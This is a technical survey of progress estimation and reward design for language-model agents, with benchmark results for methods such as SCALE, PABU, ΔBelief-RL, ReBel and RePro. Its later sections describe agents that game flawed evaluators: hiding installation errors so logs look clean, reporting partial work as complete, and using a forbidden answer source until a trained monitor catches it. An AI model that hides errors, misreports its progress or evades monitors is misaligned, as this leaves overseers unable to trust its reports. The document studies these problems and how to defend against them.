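SCALE defines progress as the change in predicted success from before an action to after its reply. In the cupboard example, this credits the lucky 0.5 to opening the cupboard rather than to taking the potato. Luck still affects a single case but averages out over possible replies. With an accurate predictor, the average change therefore equals the action's advantage even when the replies are uncertain. SCALE also adds up later changes with decreasing weights, as GAE does.

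The method gives this signal less weight when the success predictor is unreliable. The weight is the product of two measures, each limited to the range from 0 to 1. The first is the fraction by which the predictor reduces squared error compared with always predicting the average success rate. The second is the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. For example, if half of the attempts succeed, always predicting 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.25. If the predictor's error is 0.15 and its predictions are right on average, both measures are 0.4 and the weight is 0.16.

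With Qwen2.5-7B, agents trained with SCALE succeeded in 97.4% of tasks in AlfWorld, 66.5% in ScienceWorld and 83.8% in WebShop. PPO reached 80.4%, 24.0% and 68.7%, and the best competing methods reached 94.5%, 64.3% and 79.7%. The ScienceWorld figures are less meaningful because an attempt that ran out of time with any score above zero could count as a success. The success predictor was trained on the same loose definition, so it could not detect every dead end in ScienceWorld.

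Liu and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed on two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL-v4 and AppWorld, using Qwen3-8B as the agent. The table gives average scores, in percent, over four attempts per task.

| Version | BFCL-v4 | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| No reliability weighting | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| No credit from changes in predicted success | 46.25 | 43.97 |
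| No success output | 43.25 | 39.91 |
| Only the change at the next step | 39.75 | 31.14 |
| PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |

Rewarding each action only for the immediate change in predicted success worked worse than ignoring the changes. A single difference between two imperfect estimates is apparently too noisy to guide training, and becomes useful only when combined with later changes.

In the table, SCALE without its success output still beat PPO by 7 points on BFCL-v4 and 13 on AppWorld, even though removing that output would seem to leave little more than PPO. Some of SCALE's advantage over PPO therefore probably comes from something other than predicting success.

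## Agents that track their own progress: PABU and rewards for changed beliefs

PABU, which Jiang and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a single language model to estimate progress and choose actions, whereas AgentPRM uses a separate model for each. At each step, PABU's model updates its belief state, estimates its progress and picks the next command. The progress estimate is a short description of the current stage, such as "find the knife", instead of a number.

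A stage is difficult to convert into a numerical estimate of progress. PABU predicts only the current stage, not later ones, so a supervisor who reads "find the knife" can't tell whether three stages remain or eight.

### What PABU remembers

Jiang and colleagues show one step from an AlfWorld task in which the agent has to clean a knife and put it on the dining table. At that step, the agent reads the following belief state.

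| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | clean some knife and put it in diningtable |
| Current stage | find the knife |
| Last observation | cabinet 3 is open and contains a dish sponge |
| Saved observations | none |
| Available actions | commands that the game now allows, such as "go to fridge 1" |
| Actions tried at this stage | going to drawer 1; going to and opening cabinets 1, 2 and 3 |

The model replies in a fixed order. It first decides whether to save the last observation. Here it saves nothing, because the sponge is irrelevant. It then states the stage, which is still "find the knife". Finally it chooses a command, "go to diningtable 1". The model writes all three parts in one call, so the stage can depend on what it chose to save, and the command can depend on the stage.

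The agent needs more than the stage to choose its next action. After it has searched three cabinets without finding a knife, the stage is the same as at the start, so an agent that knew only the stage might open cabinet 1 again. The list of tried actions prevents this. Saved observations help when the agent needs a fact long after reading it, such as a recipe in the crafting game TextCraft.

### Learning from successful attempts

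PABU learns only from successful attempts. In AlfWorld, a larger language model marks the critical actions in each attempt and writes a stage for each one. Other environments use simpler rules. In a maze, a move is critical if it shortens the distance to the goal or leads out of a dead end. In a weather-lookup task, every query that returns a valid answer is critical.

The stage labels do not always describe the actions in their stage. In an example from the AlfWorld prompt, an agent puts two books on a bed. Picking up the first book belongs to the stage "take the book", but picking up the second belongs to "go to the bed".

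At a critical step, the model learns to choose the action the agent took in the attempt. At any other step, it learns to choose the next critical action. Suppose the agent visits two cabinets before finding a knife on the countertop. The right answer in the training example for the first step is then "go to countertop 1." Over many kitchens, this can teach the model where knives usually are, but the agent in that kitchen had no way of knowing at that step where the knife was.

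### Where the improvement came from

PABU completed 81.0% of the test tasks in eight environments from AgentGym, a collection of tasks for language-model agents. The best earlier system, ATLAS, which reads the full history, completed 65.4%. ATLAS has no published step count, but PABU averaged 9.5 steps per attempt, compared with 13.0 for AgentEvol, another full-history system. Failed attempts often run until the step limit, so some of this reduction comes from failing less often.

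Most of PABU's lead over ATLAS comes from ScienceWorld, where PABU completed 85.5% of tasks and ATLAS 42.0%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 680 tasks, 200 of them in ScienceWorld. If so, PABU solved about 106 more tasks than ATLAS, 87 of them in ScienceWorld. Jiang and colleagues state that all these systems learned from the same attempts, but they had GPT-4-Turbo write new ones for ScienceWorld that follow the game's own solutions. Without ScienceWorld, PABU's lead falls to about 4 percentage points (79.2% against 75.2%). The choice of language model matters less, since PABU still completed 78.2% of all tasks with Llama-2-7B, the model behind AgentEvol.

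Another experiment separates the effect of the belief state from that of the training method. It used AlfWorld and a small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

| Actions the model learned | What it read | Success (%) | Steps | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| every action in the attempt | full history | 48.5 | 14.5 | 1,672,162 | 22,219 |
| critical actions only | full history | 80.5 | 11.9 | 1,389,159 | 18,495 |
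| next critical action at every step | full history | 84.5 | 8.2 | 1,015,571 | 15,042 |
| next critical action at every step | PABU's belief state | 90.0 | 8.1 | 502,426 | 25,869 |

Changing the training actions raised the success rate by 36 points while the model still read the full history. Replacing the history with the belief state added 5.5 points and halved the input, though the model wrote 72% more. This replacement hardly changed the number of steps, so the shorter attempts also came from the training actions. Knowing which actions had advanced a task therefore helped much more here than a compact memory did.

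Jiang and colleagues also removed parts of the belief state one at a time. In the word-guessing game Wordle, success fell from 40% to 0% without the record of earlier guesses and to 4% without the saved feedback. In ScienceWorld, success fell from 76.5% to 34.5% without the list of available actions. Removing the saved observations made almost no difference in AlfWorld and ScienceWorld.

All of these versions include the stage description, so the experiments do not support the paper's conclusion that an explicit statement of progress is necessary. Jiang and colleagues also did not check how often the stated stage was correct.

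Because every stage in a successful attempt is eventually completed, the model also gets no training examples of impossible stages or of tasks that the agent should abandon. It may get few examples in which finished work comes undone and the agent has to return to an earlier stage. In RoboStep's tests, robots rarely recovered from such setbacks when their stored step number could only go up. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that PABU may adapt poorly to rare failures and unfamiliar observations, because the agent does not explore during training.

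### Rewarding a better guess

PABU's stage can stay at "find the knife" for ten steps while the agent rules out one cupboard after another. ΔBelief-RL, a training method presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, rewards such steps. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) used it to train an agent to play 20 Questions. The agent asks up to 20 yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, and a second language model answers them.

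After each answer, the training program looks up the probability, *b*, that the agent's own model gives to the correct word. The change in belief is

ΔBeliefₜ = log bₜ − log bₜ₋₁

and the reward for the turn is

rₜ = outcome + λ · max(ΔBeliefₜ, 0) + penalties

where λ is 0.1. Winning the game is worth 2, each turn costs 0.05, and there are larger penalties for repeated or badly formed questions.

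Suppose the secret word is "honeycrisp" and an answer raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.4. The log probability changes by log 4, or 1.39, which adds 0.139 to the reward for that turn. A rise from 0.01 to 0.04 adds the same amount, because the reward depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If the next answer lowers the probability from 0.4 to 0.2, the change is −0.69, and the formula replaces it with 0.

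Auzina and colleagues ignore negative changes in belief to avoid punishing a temporary loss of confidence, and training was less stable when they included those changes. Without them, the rewards no longer add up to the total change in belief. An agent whose belief drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and then returns to 0.4 gets a reward for the recovery, although its belief is no higher than before the drop.

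### Why this credits information gathering

A question in this game changes only what the agent knows. If 16 words are equally likely, a question that splits them in half raises the correct word's probability from 1/16 to 1/8 whichever answer comes back, a change of 0.69 in natural log probability. Guessing a single word gives a change of 2.77 if the guess is right, which has a 1/16 chance, and 0.06 if it is wrong. The average for a guess is 0.23, so the reward favours the halving question on average.

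The same calculation would work for the potato that could be in any of five places. Ruling one out raises the probability of the right place from 0.2 to 0.25, which increases its natural log by 0.22. An estimator that compares the world state with the goal state would show no progress, and language-model judges often mislabel such exploratory steps.

In the game, models trained with this method did better than models trained with StarPO, a similar method that uses only the outcome of the whole game and the penalties. Of 433 words not used in training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters found 24.8% with this method and 16.5% with StarPO. A model with 4 billion parameters found 33.7% with this method and 24.4% with StarPO. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger general model, found 14.4%.

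The skill also transferred to other tasks, where the 4-billion-parameter agent beat its StarPO counterpart by 12.6 points at guessing a city, 28.5 at solving a murder mystery with five suspects, and 11.1 at diagnosing customers' faulty products.

ΔBelief-RL also compares attempts turn by turn, while StarPO compares whole attempts, and this may explain part of ΔBelief-RL's advantage. Auzina and colleagues found that after training, the larger agent's confidence in the correct word rose faster during a game. The smaller agent's confidence did not rise faster, although it also won more games.

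The weight on the belief term, λ, needs to be chosen carefully, because training collapsed when it was 0.5 or more. The raw changes in belief range from about −22 to 24, so even with λ at 0.1, a single turn could add 2.4 to the reward, which is more than a win adds.

### What the method needs

ΔBelief-RL requires a known answer during training and access to the model's probabilities. It also assumes that only one answer is right, a limit that Auzina and colleagues mention. If several pairs of shoes meet a customer's requirements, a reward for confidence in one pair would discourage the agent from considering the others. Once the agent is in use, nobody knows the answer in advance, so a supervisor cannot use *b* to estimate progress.

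Several related methods from 2026 change parts of this design:

- *CIGPO* (2026) takes the probability from a frozen reference model, so training the agent does not change the instrument that measures it.
- *TreeHCA* (2026) keeps the negative changes. A fall in the correct answer's likelihood is a reason to go back to the point before that turn and try alternatives.
- *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) adds the average result of sampled continuations, because a question's immediate gain ignores what it makes possible later. A question that brings in nothing new scores below the average for that point in the conversation.
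- *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) rewards the information a question is expected to bring, together with the chance of a correct guess within three turns.

Rewarding changes in the probability of success is one way to avoid needing a known answer. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes an earlier method, IGPO, as doing this. According to the survey, IGPO's main limitation is that it needs a reliable estimate of success at every turn, which many tasks do not provide.

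### When a belief stops matching the world

Even an agent trained to ask questions can lose track of what it has learned. Auzina and colleagues show a game in which the 4-billion-parameter agent learns that the secret fruit is an apple, a pear or an orange, then asks about bananas, grapes, peaches and pineapples.

*Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines *belief drift* as a growing mismatch between an agent's beliefs and the world. In the paper's example, an agent is sure a key is in a box, opens the box, finds it empty, and keeps searching it. If the only reward comes at the end, the agent learns that the attempt failed but not that the failure began with a wrong belief.

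The ReBel method makes the agent write its belief before each action. In AlfWorld, the belief lists the current phase, the target object, known locations, places already visited and a prediction of the next reply. At the next step, the agent sees this belief, the new observation and its two most recent actions, but none of the earlier observations.

The training program then checks the facts in the belief against the next observation. The consistency reward is the share of checkable facts that are right, so if two out of three are right, the reward is 0.67. The program keeps facts it can't check yet in a buffer. If a later observation shows whether one is right, the reward goes to the step at which the agent wrote it. The method therefore doesn't need a known answer, but someone has to define the facts and a way to check them in advance.

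This reward treats exploration differently from ΔBelief-RL. If the agent opens the box expecting to find the key and it isn't there, the wrong belief adds nothing to the reward, even though the agent has learned something useful. ΔBelief-RL would reward the step because the agent now assigns a higher probability to the key's true location. A reward based on the share of correct beliefs can also be high when the agent is wrong about the fact that matters most. An agent that is right about nine obvious facts and wrong about the key still scores 0.9.

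ReBel's second component changes training to compare actions that agents took while they had the same belief. If two agents both believe they are holding a clean mug, and one goes to the coffee machine while the other opens a drawer, the difference in their results is evidence about which action was better. GiGPO, the strongest competing method, instead compares actions that agents took after identical observations, which can come from very different situations, as in the toaster example.

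### How much the belief reward added

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, ReBel completed 93.2% of AlfWorld tasks and 75.1% of WebShop tasks. GRPO, a standard method that compares whole attempts, reached 72.8% and 56.8%, and GiGPO reached 86.7% and 67.4%, taking its better result in each environment. ReBel's average WebShop score was lower than GiGPO's, at 79.8 against 83.5, so it bought the exact product more often but did worse on partial matches. ReBel also began with brief training on expert attempts, which alone gave a success rate of only 3.6% in AlfWorld.

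Tang and colleagues added the components one by one in AlfWorld.

| Version | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO after the same initial training | 60.9 |
| with written beliefs | 78.1 |
| with comparisons between steps that share a belief | 93.0 |
| with the consistency reward | 96.9 |

With the consistency reward, ReBel solved five more of the 128 test tasks, a difference of 3.9 points. This could easily be chance, because ReBel's success rate in the main experiment had a standard deviation of 4.1 points between training runs. The evidence that rewarding accurate beliefs helps is therefore weak, despite the paper's title. Nearly all of the improvement came from writing beliefs down and using them to group similar steps.

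A printed attempt also shows that ReBel can succeed with poor predictions. The agent completes its task, putting a clean mug in the coffee machine, in eight steps. Only one of the seven predictions that can be compared with the reply that followed is right. Before cleaning the mug, for instance, the agent predicts a list of objects in the sink. Its record of the mug's location stays correct throughout, which was enough for this task.

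### Self-reported progress

When the same model acts and reports its progress, one misunderstanding can cause errors in both its actions and its progress estimates. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of product pages. If a separate estimator had the same error rate and its errors were independent of the agent's, both would misread the same page only 1% of the time. If the agent instead bases its progress estimate on its own reading, the misreading affects both its actions and its estimate on all 10% of those pages.

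In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that asking for a progress estimate can lower an agent's success rate. They had two models state their progress as a percentage before each action in WebShop. Success fell from 57.4% to 53.5% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and from 42.8% to 36.3% for GPT-5.1. One agent reported 80% because it treated an available colour as already selected.

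The researchers then showed the models example attempts with progress estimates that the same model had written after learning the result. Success rose to 59.6% and 47.3%. Examples with random percentages and made-up explanations gave 57.8% and 45.3%, so meaningful estimates added about two points. The rest of the gain for GPT-5.1 came from seeing examples at all.

Their training method, RePro, builds on this difference. The agent estimates its progress while it works. After the attempt, it reads the whole record and the outcome, then re-estimates its progress at each step. The reward includes the environment's own reward, a tenth of each increase in these later estimates, and terms that encourage the first estimates to agree with the later ones.

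The researchers also tried using the agent's reported progress directly as a reward. The table compares average success rates, in percent, late in training.

| Task and model size | Progress stated but not rewarded | Reported progress as reward | RePro |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, 1.5B | 67.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| WebShop, 3B | 68.2 | 70.9 | 79.7 |
| WebShop, 7B | 74.7 | 70.6 | 80.5 |
| AlfWorld, 1.5B | 78.5 | 65.6 | 96.0 |
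| AlfWorld, 7B | 91.4 | 96.6 | 97.5 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles), 4B | 74.1 | 80.1 | 81.6 |

Rewarding the agent's own report helped in four settings and hurt in two, by as much as 13 points. RePro improved on the first column in every setting. Some of this improvement came from its initial training on reflections written by another model. In WebShop, the best results of agents with that training but no progress rewards were 5 to 7 points below RePro's.

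The estimates themselves are harder to assess because WebShop has no true progress labels. Ma and colleagues measured the gap between the average estimates in successful and failed attempts. For agents that had to state their progress but got no reward for it, the gap was at most 2 points out of 100. The smallest model's estimates rose almost perfectly in line with elapsed time, whether the attempt succeeded or failed, and the 7-billion-parameter model's estimates barely changed from step to step.

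RePro's gaps were 6, 32 and 19 points for the three model sizes. However, the agent made the underlying estimates after learning the outcome and under instructions that a successful attempt should end near 100, so a gap is expected. The gap does not show that the agent could tell success from failure while still working, which a supervisor would need.

One of RePro's failures shows the danger. The agent was looking for a dress shirt, mistook a Henley T-shirt for one and put its progress at 100%. It lowered the estimate to 0% after choosing the wrong colour, but never corrected its mistake about the type of shirt. The estimate was back at 100% when it bought the T-shirt.

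## Training or searching against a flawed estimate

An estimator can do well on recorded attempts and still mislead an agent that uses it. These attempts come from experts, random commands or earlier agents, and nobody produced them to get a high estimate. But a search or training procedure that favours high estimates also favours attempts that the estimator wrongly rates highly. The harm depends partly on how the estimate is converted into a reward.

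### Paying for the level or for the change

Using the progress label itself as the reward at each step can favour an agent that never finishes, even when the labels are exactly right. In the potato task, an agent that finishes in six steps collects 3.5 (the sum of the labels from 0.17 to 1.00), and the attempt ends. Another agent carries the hot potato to the dining table and waits there until a 20-step limit. It collects 2.5 for its first five steps and 0.83 for each of the other 15, for a total of about 15.

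Discounting later rewards does little to stop the agent from delaying. Waiting one step before putting the potato down adds 0.83 now and multiplies the final 1.00 by the discount factor γ, so waiting gives a higher discounted return whenever γ is above 0.17.

If the reward is instead the change in the label since the previous step, an agent earns a total of 1.00 for finishing and 0.83 for waiting at the table, however long it waits. An agent that repeatedly picks the potato up and puts it back gains nothing overall, because the two changes cancel. This works only if decreases count as well as increases. ΔBelief-RL replaces negative changes with zero, which would let the agent gain 0.17 every time it picked the potato up.

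Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, compared rewarding the change in progress with rewarding the level of progress on simulated robot arms. A language model wrote a program that computes progress from the robot's exact state. The normal method rewards the change in progress and adds a bonus for success. With the level-based reward, the reward per attempt kept rising during training, while the success rate rose at first and then fell. That version may also have lacked the success bonus, which could explain part of the fall.

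### What potential-based shaping guarantees

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping, the added reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that EPIC distance ignores, does not change which policies are best. Φ can be a progress estimate. Over an attempt of T steps, the added rewards come to

Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every Φ between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains, the starting term is the same for every policy, and the end term vanishes if the attempt goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Single steps around a loop can still earn positive amounts, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that no policy can raise its total by looping.

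Real attempts end, so the end term matters. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) handles it by setting Φ to zero at every terminal state. In the potato task, with γ at 1 and a starting estimate of 0, the agent earns 0.17 for each of its first five steps. At the last step it receives 1 from the environment for succeeding and loses the 0.83 it has earned, for a net 0.17. An agent that waits at the table loses its 0.83 when time runs out. The totals are 1 and 0, the same as with the environment's reward alone.

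This protection holds however wrong the estimates are. Zhang and colleagues show, for one standard algorithm, that adding Φ to the reward has the same effect as adding it to the agent's initial guesses about the value of each action. A bad estimate therefore acts like a bad initial guess, which can slow learning but which further experience can correct.

Rewarding an agent for changes in estimated progress, without subtracting the last estimate at the end of the episode, does not protect against errors in the estimator. The total reward is the last estimate minus the first, so an agent that causes the estimator to return 1 by mistake gets as much reward as one that finishes the task.

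A progress estimator reads the history, not the world state, but *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the same cancellation works when Φ depends on the history. The number subtracted at one step has to match the number added at the step before. A language-model judge may score the same history differently on a second reading, so the simplest way to ensure a match is to store each score and reuse it. Φ must also depend only on what has happened so far, which rules out the estimates that RePro's agents make after learning the outcome.

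The theorem doesn't cover a penalty for repeated commands, like the one in StateFactory's planning agent, because the agent never gets the penalty back. Suppose an agent has to read a thermometer until a liquid boils, which takes 12 repeated readings, and it loses 0.1 for each one. The penalties add up to 1.2, more than the reward of 1 for success, so giving up becomes the best policy. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any such reward into potential form and a 2022 finding that the conversion can change the best policy. The 2022 work proposed shrinking the added reward to zero by the end of training.

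The theorem also applies only to agents that maximise their total reward. An agent that always picks the command with the largest immediate rise is picking the highest next estimate, and the estimates do not cancel out. In the BlocksWorld tower, such an agent would not take the first block off.

### When more search lowers the success rate

Selecting the highest-scoring of many attempts can make an estimator's rare mistakes common. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of its attempts, and an estimator scores each success 0.9. Another 2% of attempts are failures that it scores 1.0, and it gives the other failures low scores. This estimator correctly classifies 98% of recorded attempts as successes or failures.

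If a search makes n attempts and keeps the one with the highest score, it succeeds when at least one attempt is a success and none is an overrated failure. The probability of this is 0.98ⁿ − 0.68ⁿ. The success rate is 30% with one attempt, rises to 71% with four and 81% with eight, then falls to 72% with 16 and 27% with 64.

Xi and colleagues observed such declines in WebShop with the outcome model and the value-only model they compared with AgentPRM. The table shows success rates, in percent, for three sizes of beam search, from 2×2 (two partial attempts with two next actions each) to 8×8.

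| Agent | Estimator | 2×2 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | outcome model | 19.5 | 18.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | value-only model | 30.0 | 50.0 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AgentPRM | 30.5 | 51.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | outcome model | 51.0 | 59.0 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | value-only model | 50.5 | 59.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | AgentPRM | 61.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |

The smaller agent succeeded 30.5% of the time without any search, and the largest search with the outcome model reduced that rate by almost three quarters. The larger agent's declines of 2 and 4.5 points are small enough to be due to chance in a test of 100 tasks. In BabyAI and TextCraft, the same models' results mostly stayed steady or improved as the search grew.

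Xi and colleagues suggest false positives or reward hacking as possible causes but did not test either. A simpler explanation for the worst result may be that the outcome model was trained on complete attempts, while beam search used it to score unfinished ones.

### Choudhury's training runs

Training against a flawed estimate can do more damage than searching against it, because the agent can learn to produce the attempts that the estimator overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied this effect in language models. Choudhury found it in a text-based agent in AlfWorld.

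Choudhury trained an estimator of success probability on 10,000 attempts and then trained a three-billion-parameter agent to choose actions that the estimator scored highly. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82% to 70%, even though its average estimated score on validation data rose throughout.

The training method already penalised the agent for moving away from the policy whose attempts had trained the estimator. Choudhury therefore tested the effect of more training data by also training estimators on 70,000 attempts. The paper plots success and estimated score together only for the smaller data set, so it does not show how much the larger one would have delayed the decline.

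Choudhury also trained several estimators on different parts of the data, since disagreement between them might have revealed the problem, but all their scores kept rising. They probably shared the same gaps, because none of their training data included the behaviour the agent learned later. The only reliable warning was the true success rate, which takes a lot of resources to measure.

Training can plateau because of the situations and actions the agent has met, as well as because of a flawed estimate. This was part of the limit in the main experiment, where the first round of training ended at 73.9% success. With the same estimator, success reached 82% when half of the training situations came from an expert's attempts, and 84% when the prompt encouraged the agent to try different strategies.

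Another run with 10,000 attempts was unstable, with success dropping from 64% to 32% before it recovered. Choudhury steadied it by mixing in the judgment of a reference policy, μ, which succeeded 65% of the time. The new training target for the estimator was

(1 − α) · Q^π(s, a) + α · A^μ(s, a)

where Q^π is the agent's expected final reward, A^μ is how much the action improves on the reference policy's usual choice, and α was 0.5. Success then climbed steadily to 82%. The reference policy's values came from 70,000 attempts, so the extra data may deserve as much credit as the formula. A^μ contains a potential difference, with the reference policy's value as Φ. The 1999 theorem still does not apply, because the agent learned to maximise the score of each action and not a sum in which the terms cancel.

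### What the evaluator cannot see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed training on feedback from a person who sees only part of the state. The evaluator reads the observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and rates the attempt by its expected value under that belief. Let G be an attempt's true value and G_obs the evaluator's rating. The rating can be wrong in two directions:

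- overestimation error: E⁺ = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation error: E⁻ = max(0, G − G_obs)

J and J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over a policy's attempts. Training on the evaluator's feedback leads to the policy with the highest J_obs. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average E⁺ and its J_obs are both higher than those of the truly best policy. It shows *overjustification* if its average E⁻ and its J are both lower than those of the truly best policy. Neither definition refers to the agent's intentions.

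The main theorem assumes that a given state always produces the same observation. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This is because J_obs equals J plus the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻, so a policy with a lower J can have a higher J_obs only if its average E⁺ is higher or its average E⁻ is lower. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates this as an inequality in which the inferior policy's gain from misjudgment must be at least as large as its loss in true value.

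Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads a log. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. Success is worth 4, a failure shown in the log is worth −2, and a failure that the agent hides is worth −4 because nobody knows to repair it. When the log shows no outcome, the evaluator thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent did nothing, which is worth 0. The evaluator therefore rates such a log −1.

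| Behaviour | True average value | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| try, and report errors | 1 | 1 |
| try, and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 |
| do nothing | 0 | −1 |

Training an agent on the evaluator's ratings teaches it to hide errors, because logs that report no errors get higher ratings. If the evaluator estimated a greater than 50% chance of a hidden failure when a log reported no errors, reporting errors would get the higher rating.

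An evaluator that overestimates the chance of skipped work causes the opposite problem. Suppose an installation always works, is worth 4 and normally leaves no message, but the evaluator assigns a 50% probability to the agent having skipped it. The rating is then 2. Now suppose the agent adds a long report, and the effort of reading it reduces the true value to 3. The report removes the evaluator's doubt, so the rating is also 3. Training therefore favours adding the report, even though the true value is higher without it.

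In simulations of two such cases, with a program as the evaluator, the agent's behaviour changed at almost exactly the levels of suspicion that the theory predicted. Lang and colleagues then gave the training procedure the evaluator's beliefs. This led to the best policy in three of four settings, while ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth, several reward functions fitted the evaluator's feedback equally well, and the procedure selected a wrong one. The same ambiguity existed in one of the three successful settings, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

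Unlike this evaluator, a progress estimator usually reads everything the agent reads, but the agent still decides what both of them find out. In the shared kitchen example, where the potato is probably hot but the agent has not checked, an estimator that assumes the most likely state overestimates progress by 0.15 on average. Examining the potato would remove that excess, so training on this estimate would teach the agent not to examine it. An estimator that returned the expected progress would not create this incentive.

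Later work has tried to make the evaluator's beliefs easier to model. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) represent a belief by how strongly the evaluator thinks certain features are present, because people do not form probabilities over whole sequences of states. They discuss a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was in front of a ball and evaluators sometimes thought it was holding the ball. If the training procedure accounted for this mistake, it could treat the evaluators' praise as praise for grasping. The paper is theoretical and does not test the idea on an agent.

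### Retraining the estimator with the agent

In the installation example, the evaluator's 25% may have been accurate for the agent before training. Once the agent always tries and always hides its errors, a silent log always means a failure. An evaluator who learned this would rate hiding errors at 0, its true value, and reporting errors would again score higher. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between J_obs and J disappears if the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it. Retraining the estimator on the agent's latest attempts is a rough way to keep it up to date.

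Choudhury's three rounds of retraining support this approach. In each round, success levelled off and then rose again after retraining.

Choudhury also tested InversePRM, which learns from an expert's attempts and needs no success labels. Its estimator is trained to distinguish the expert's steps from those of every earlier version of the agent. If one version learns a behavior that exploits the estimator, that behavior therefore becomes a negative example in the next round. The agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 82.8% after one round and 86.6% after two, compared with 91.0% for the expert. The comparison with ordinary retraining is uneven because InversePRM had 10,000 expert attempts to learn from.

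Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *RLAnything*, trained the agent and the estimator continuously. For each step in AlfWorld, a 14-billion-parameter language model gives three separate verdicts, each +1 or −1. The reward for step i is

Rᵢ = O + λ · (average verdict)

where O is +1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed, and λ is normally 1. The language model's own reward for a verdict is Rᵢ multiplied by that verdict, so it gains by approving steps with a positive Rᵢ and rejecting those with a negative one. The full system also rewrites tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The table gives percentages.

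| Version | Success, familiar tasks | Success, unfamiliar tasks | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 39.0 | 44.9 | 47.0 | 59.6 |
| fixed estimator | 51.1 | 59.3 | 47.0 | 59.6 |
| retrained estimator | 55.6 | 61.8 | 52.4 | 61.1 |
| retrained estimator, rewritten tasks | 60.2 | 63.6 | 56.4 | 62.5 |

Retraining the estimator added 4.5 percentage points on familiar tasks and 2.5 on unfamiliar ones. These gains amount to about six of 140 test tasks and three of 134, so they could be due to chance. The training curves are also better with retraining, as are the results on computer-use and coding tasks, though most of those gains are small too.

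The estimator remained weak. Random guessing between its two possible verdicts would match the step labels about half the time, and those labels came from a stronger language model rather than people. Even so, agents trained with it improved a good deal, probably because every reward included the true outcome.

Another weakness of the method is that it compares the three verdicts on a step only with one another, so the estimator learns nothing when they agree. If all three approve a useless step in a failed attempt, the mistake goes uncorrected. Language-model judges lean towards approval, which makes this more likely.

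### Checking against outcomes and seeing more

RLAnything's formula limits how far the estimator can mislead the agent. With λ at 1, a step in a successful attempt earns between 0 and 2, and a step in a failed attempt earns between −2 and 0, so no verdict can make a step from a failure worth more than a step from a success. With λ at 4, the ranges overlap and the verdicts can outweigh the outcome. Wang and colleagues compared three values of λ over 100 training steps. Success was 48.0% with λ at 1/4, 54.1% at 1 and 53.3% at 4, so giving the verdicts too little weight reduced success more than letting them outweigh the outcome. The decline Choudhury reported began after 400 steps, so a test of 100 may have been too short to reveal any harm.

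On computer-use tasks, Wang and colleagues got better results from the retrained estimator's verdicts alone than from outcomes alone. The estimator had itself learned from outcomes, so this does not show that a training procedure can do without them.

An outcome check depends on how much of the outcome the evaluator can see. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception in agents, includes a case in which an agent correctly diagnosed a software defect but reported completing more of the work than its files showed. According to the benchmark's analysis, when recipients see only a final report, incentives can lead agents to present partial progress as completion.

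The obvious remedy is to let the evaluator see more, and Li and colleagues tested this together with retraining. Their agents answered questions by searching for information, but could also use a forbidden source of answers. When the reward depended only on what an ordinary evaluator would see, use of the forbidden source rose from less than 1% of attempts to nearly 100% for all three language models tested. The researchers then added a monitor that reads the whole attempt and points out violations, and a separate model that checks the monitor's claims.

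Even with a fixed monitor that saw the whole attempt, the agents still used the forbidden source in 25% to 97% of attempts, depending on the model. When the monitor kept training alongside the agent, use fell to 0.0% for all three models, and the agents answered more questions correctly by permitted means than they had before training. A three-billion-parameter monitor also worked for an eight-billion-parameter agent.

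The result depended on a text match that rejects any accusation from the monitor whose quoted evidence does not appear in the record. Without this check, use of the forbidden source stayed close to 100%.

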